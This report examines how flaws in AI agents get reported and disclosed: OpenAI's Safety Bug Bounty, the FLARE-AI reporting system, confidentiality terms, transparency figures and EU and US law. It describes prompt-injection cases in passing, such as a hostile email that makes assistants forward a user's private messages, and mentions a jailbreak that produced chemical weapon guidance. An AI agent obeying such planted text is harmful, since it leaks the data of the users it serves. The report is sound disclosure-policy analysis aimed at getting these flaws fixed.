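A report to the Safety Bug Bounty goes to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, but the same flaw may exist in other companies' products. Agents built on language models share a basic weakness to prompt injection, so an email that hijacks one may well hijack another. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, argues for a unified disclosure process partly because flaws transfer between AI systems.

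Telling every affected company about a flaw doesn't guarantee that any will act. Piao and colleagues cite a case in which a research team reported that an invisible change to a text's encoding could be used against several commercial language models. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

### One flaw, several reports

Suppose a researcher writes a hostile email that makes ChatGPT's agent forward a user's messages, then finds that nearly the same email works on assistants from Google and Anthropic. The researcher has to report it to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, to Google through its own site and to Anthropic through HackerOne. The researcher may also want to report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes among software companies since 1988. These four forms have at least 30 required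 fields in total, by Longpre and colleagues' counts.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling out forms. Gathering the proof may be harder than filling out the forms. The companies ask for different kinds of proof, so the researcher has to repeat the tests on each product and describe the results differently each time.

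Each company may pay separately, so a researcher has a reason to file with the ones that run bounties. The researcher has much less reason to warn a small company that built an email assistant on someone else's model, and many such companies have no public address for reports.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. Bugcrowd's standard terms make a submission the company's confidential information, so a researcher who reports to OpenAI first might need its permission before describing the same email to Google. The researcher could argue that the flaw in Google's assistant is a separate finding, but filing all the reports on the same day would be safer.

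*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) finds the same ambiguity in the nondisclosure agreements for private jailbreak bounties. Anthropic avoids this in its unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, and Anthropic explicitly lets researchers send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. OpenAI could remove the doubt about prompt injections by adding a similar permission to its Bugcrowd rules.

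OpenAI itself could also pass on the warning. In its November 2025 vulnerability policy, OpenAI promises not to disclose a report outside the company and "relevant partners", but does not say who they are. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share information about such flaws. How much they use it is not public, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

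### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, so that a researcher could write one report and send it to everyone affected. Besides comparing 12 existing systems, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including two people from OpenAI and one from Bugcrowd. They identified five problems that a better system would have to solve:

- Researchers often don't know which reporting channels exist, or what will happen to a report after they send it.
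- Organizations accept different kinds of flaws and classify them in incompatible ways.
- Forms vary widely in what they collect, and many leave out details that reviewers need.
- Organizations seldom pass reports on, and they have no common format that would let software do it for them.
- Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse images generated by a model.

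OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems, had 53. A short form discourages fewer people from reporting, but reviewers may have to write back for missing information. The FLARE-AI form covers 22 kinds of information, compared with 11 on OpenAI's form and 19 on MITRE's, but requires only 6 of its 17 to 30 fields.

The researcher with the hostile email would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI does not accept the report and refers the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which later questions appear. For example, someone reporting a flaw that nobody has exploited yet does not have to describe victims'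 losses.

The researcher then names the affected products and describes the attack. Based on those answers, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the three developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI flaws. It sends each recipient the researcher chooses a copy that the recipient's software can read. Researchers can also download the report and distribute it themselves. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports that an attacker could steal.

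That is how the finished system should work. The version Zhu and colleagues released on July 1, 2026 was a demonstration that sent reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on its development, but neither the paper nor the launch post mentions any of them adopting the form. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage with it.

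Even if FLARE-AI worked fully, it might not replace the Bugcrowd form for someone who wants to be paid. In its 2024 security rules, OpenAI told researchers to use Bugcrowd for all communication about vulnerabilities, so a report sent another way might alert the company without earning a reward. Sending the report to several organizations at once could also conflict with OpenAI's confidentiality rules. OpenAI would have to change its terms to solve either problem.

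The research also predates the Safety Bug Bounty. The consultations took place between June and August 2025, and the researchers last checked OpenAI's Bugcrowd form that September, six months before the new program opened. Their figures therefore describe the form for conventional vulnerabilities, and OpenAI may ask for different information in the safety program. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster.

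### The case for wider disclosure

Many of the same researchers had argued for a shared system in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), the authors' summary of the paper, lists their proposals: a standard report, legal language that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, bounties for AI flaws, and a central organization to coordinate reports among everyone affected. The Safety Bug Bounty is roughly the kind of bounty they proposed, and OpenAI's safe harbor provides some of the legal protection, but OpenAI can't supply the central organization alone.

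In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, Longpre says that without such a system, people who find a flaw usually either email the developer privately, after which it is never heard of again, or post it on social media to shame the company. Neither ensures that the flaw gets fixed. Longpre draws the lesson that "sunlight is the best disinfectant" from the history of software companies, which also once didn't want to hear about security bugs.

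Research on ordinary software, cited by Longpre and colleagues, supports this. It found that disclosure by outsiders improved security and got patches released much faster. The evidence applies only partly to agents, since prompt injection has no complete fix, but public pressure can still push a company to make partial fixes.

Publishing a report also helps people who have no part in fixing the flaw. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak on its own servers without telling even Radware, which had reported it, so outsiders could not have learned about the flaw from the fix. Once Radware published its account, an employer could reconsider whether staff should connect their mailboxes to ChatGPT, and other developers could test the same attack on their own agents.

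### Reasons for confidentiality

The most obvious reason to keep a report private is that the flaw may still work. Publishing a prompt injection is especially risky because the attack is text, such as a hostile email, that anyone can paste into a new message. Exploiting a published weakness in ordinary software often requires writing a program.

Copycats are still a danger after OpenAI fixes its own product, because they can reword the email or try it on another company's agent. Since the same attack can work on different companies' agents, there is a strong reason to tell other developers early, but also a reason not to tell everyone at the same time.

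Some reports also contain weapon instructions or strangers' private data, which fixing the model doesn't make safe to publish.

These are good reasons to delay publication and omit details, but not to keep every finding secret forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep harmful answers and complete prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers would also be free to notify governments and other affected developers. Under these terms, the researcher in the earlier example could report that an email had made three assistants forward private messages, and explain which controls had failed, without publishing the email. That report would still give attackers a hint, but it would be much less useful to them than the email itself.

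Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also have less respectable motives. Developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves and look better if they grade them leniently. A written record of a known danger might also help someone sue for negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. An understaffed safety team could have ignored the email just as easily as a company worried about lawsuits, so the lack of a proper response is troubling but isn't evidence of a legal strategy.

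In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would grade reports by a common standard, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The main drawback is that the clearinghouse would hold working attacks on many companies' products, which would make it a very attractive target.

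When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it allows itself more freedom to publish than it gives outside researchers. Under its outbound policy, OpenAI normally waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. But it may inform the public or bodies such as CISA without that consent if, for example, attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the vendor is unlikely to act. It also says it generally won't take part in bug bounty programs.

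### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has published little about the Safety Bug Bounty's results. In its launch post, OpenAI explained what it wanted researchers to find but did not promise to publish findings, fixes or rejection rates. Pogorelec's account of the November 2026 changes to the security program contains no such figures for the safety program either. Bugcrowd shows how many reports have earned rewards and the average payment, but not what the flaws were or whether OpenAI fixed them.

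The CVE catalog, the standard public record of software vulnerabilities, doesn't fill the gap. Many companies list their vulnerabilities there, and each one gets a shared reference number. OpenAI assigns these numbers for its own products and maintains a disclosure page for the public entries. But its policy excludes flaws in model behavior, and it generally doesn't assign numbers to faults on its servers. A programming mistake in the Atlas browser that users install could therefore get a public entry, while a hostile email that hijacks the agent inside Atlas probably wouldn't.

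Most of what outsiders know about hijacked OpenAI agents comes from OpenAI's own tests and from researchers who chose to publish. Neither shows how well the bounty works. These figures would help:

| Figure | What it would help outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| Reports received in each category | Which flaws researchers are looking for |
| Rejections, by reason | Whether poor reports or strict rules explain the small number of rewards |
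| Prompt injections rejected for working less than half the time, by severity | Whether the threshold turns away serious attacks |
| Reports moved to the security program | How many hijacked agents the safety program's count leaves out |
| Time from report to fix | How long users remained exposed |
| Valid reports still unresolved | Whether OpenAI fixes the difficult flaws as well as the easy ones |
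| Fixes that researchers later bypassed | Whether the repairs last |

The average time from report to fix would be misleading if OpenAI published it alone. Suppose the company accepted ten reports, fixed six in an average of 20 days and left four open for a year. An average that counted only completed fixes would be 20 days, leaving out the four open reports.

Publishing all these figures would help attackers very little. The program had rewarded so few reports by June 2026 that a detailed monthly breakdown could reveal an individual unfixed flaw, but OpenAI could avoid this by publishing annually. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar statistics on jailbreaks, covering how often researchers find them in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix.

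### What the law requires

A flaw report describes something that could cause harm, while an incident report describes harm that has already happened. A researcher who uses an email to hijack an agent in a test account has found a flaw, and an incident occurs if a thief uses the same email to steal strangers' bank statements.

AI laws have so far focused on incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Longpre and colleagues say such frameworks are only beginning to make incident reporting mandatory. The act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A successful test on a researcher's own account has no victim, so it would not normally count as a serious incident under either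 rule.

Two other EU laws deal more directly with flaws. The NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up processes for coordinated disclosure, which give researchers somewhere to send a report. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers, who must also notify authorities about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Neither law requires OpenAI to publish its bounty's rejection rate or to warn Google about a hostile email that no criminal has used.

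The United States requires civilian federal agencies and government IT contractors to have vulnerability disclosure policies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that recent federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, to which FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could contribute. A clearinghouse could warn every affected developer, but the call for one does not require OpenAI to share anything with it.
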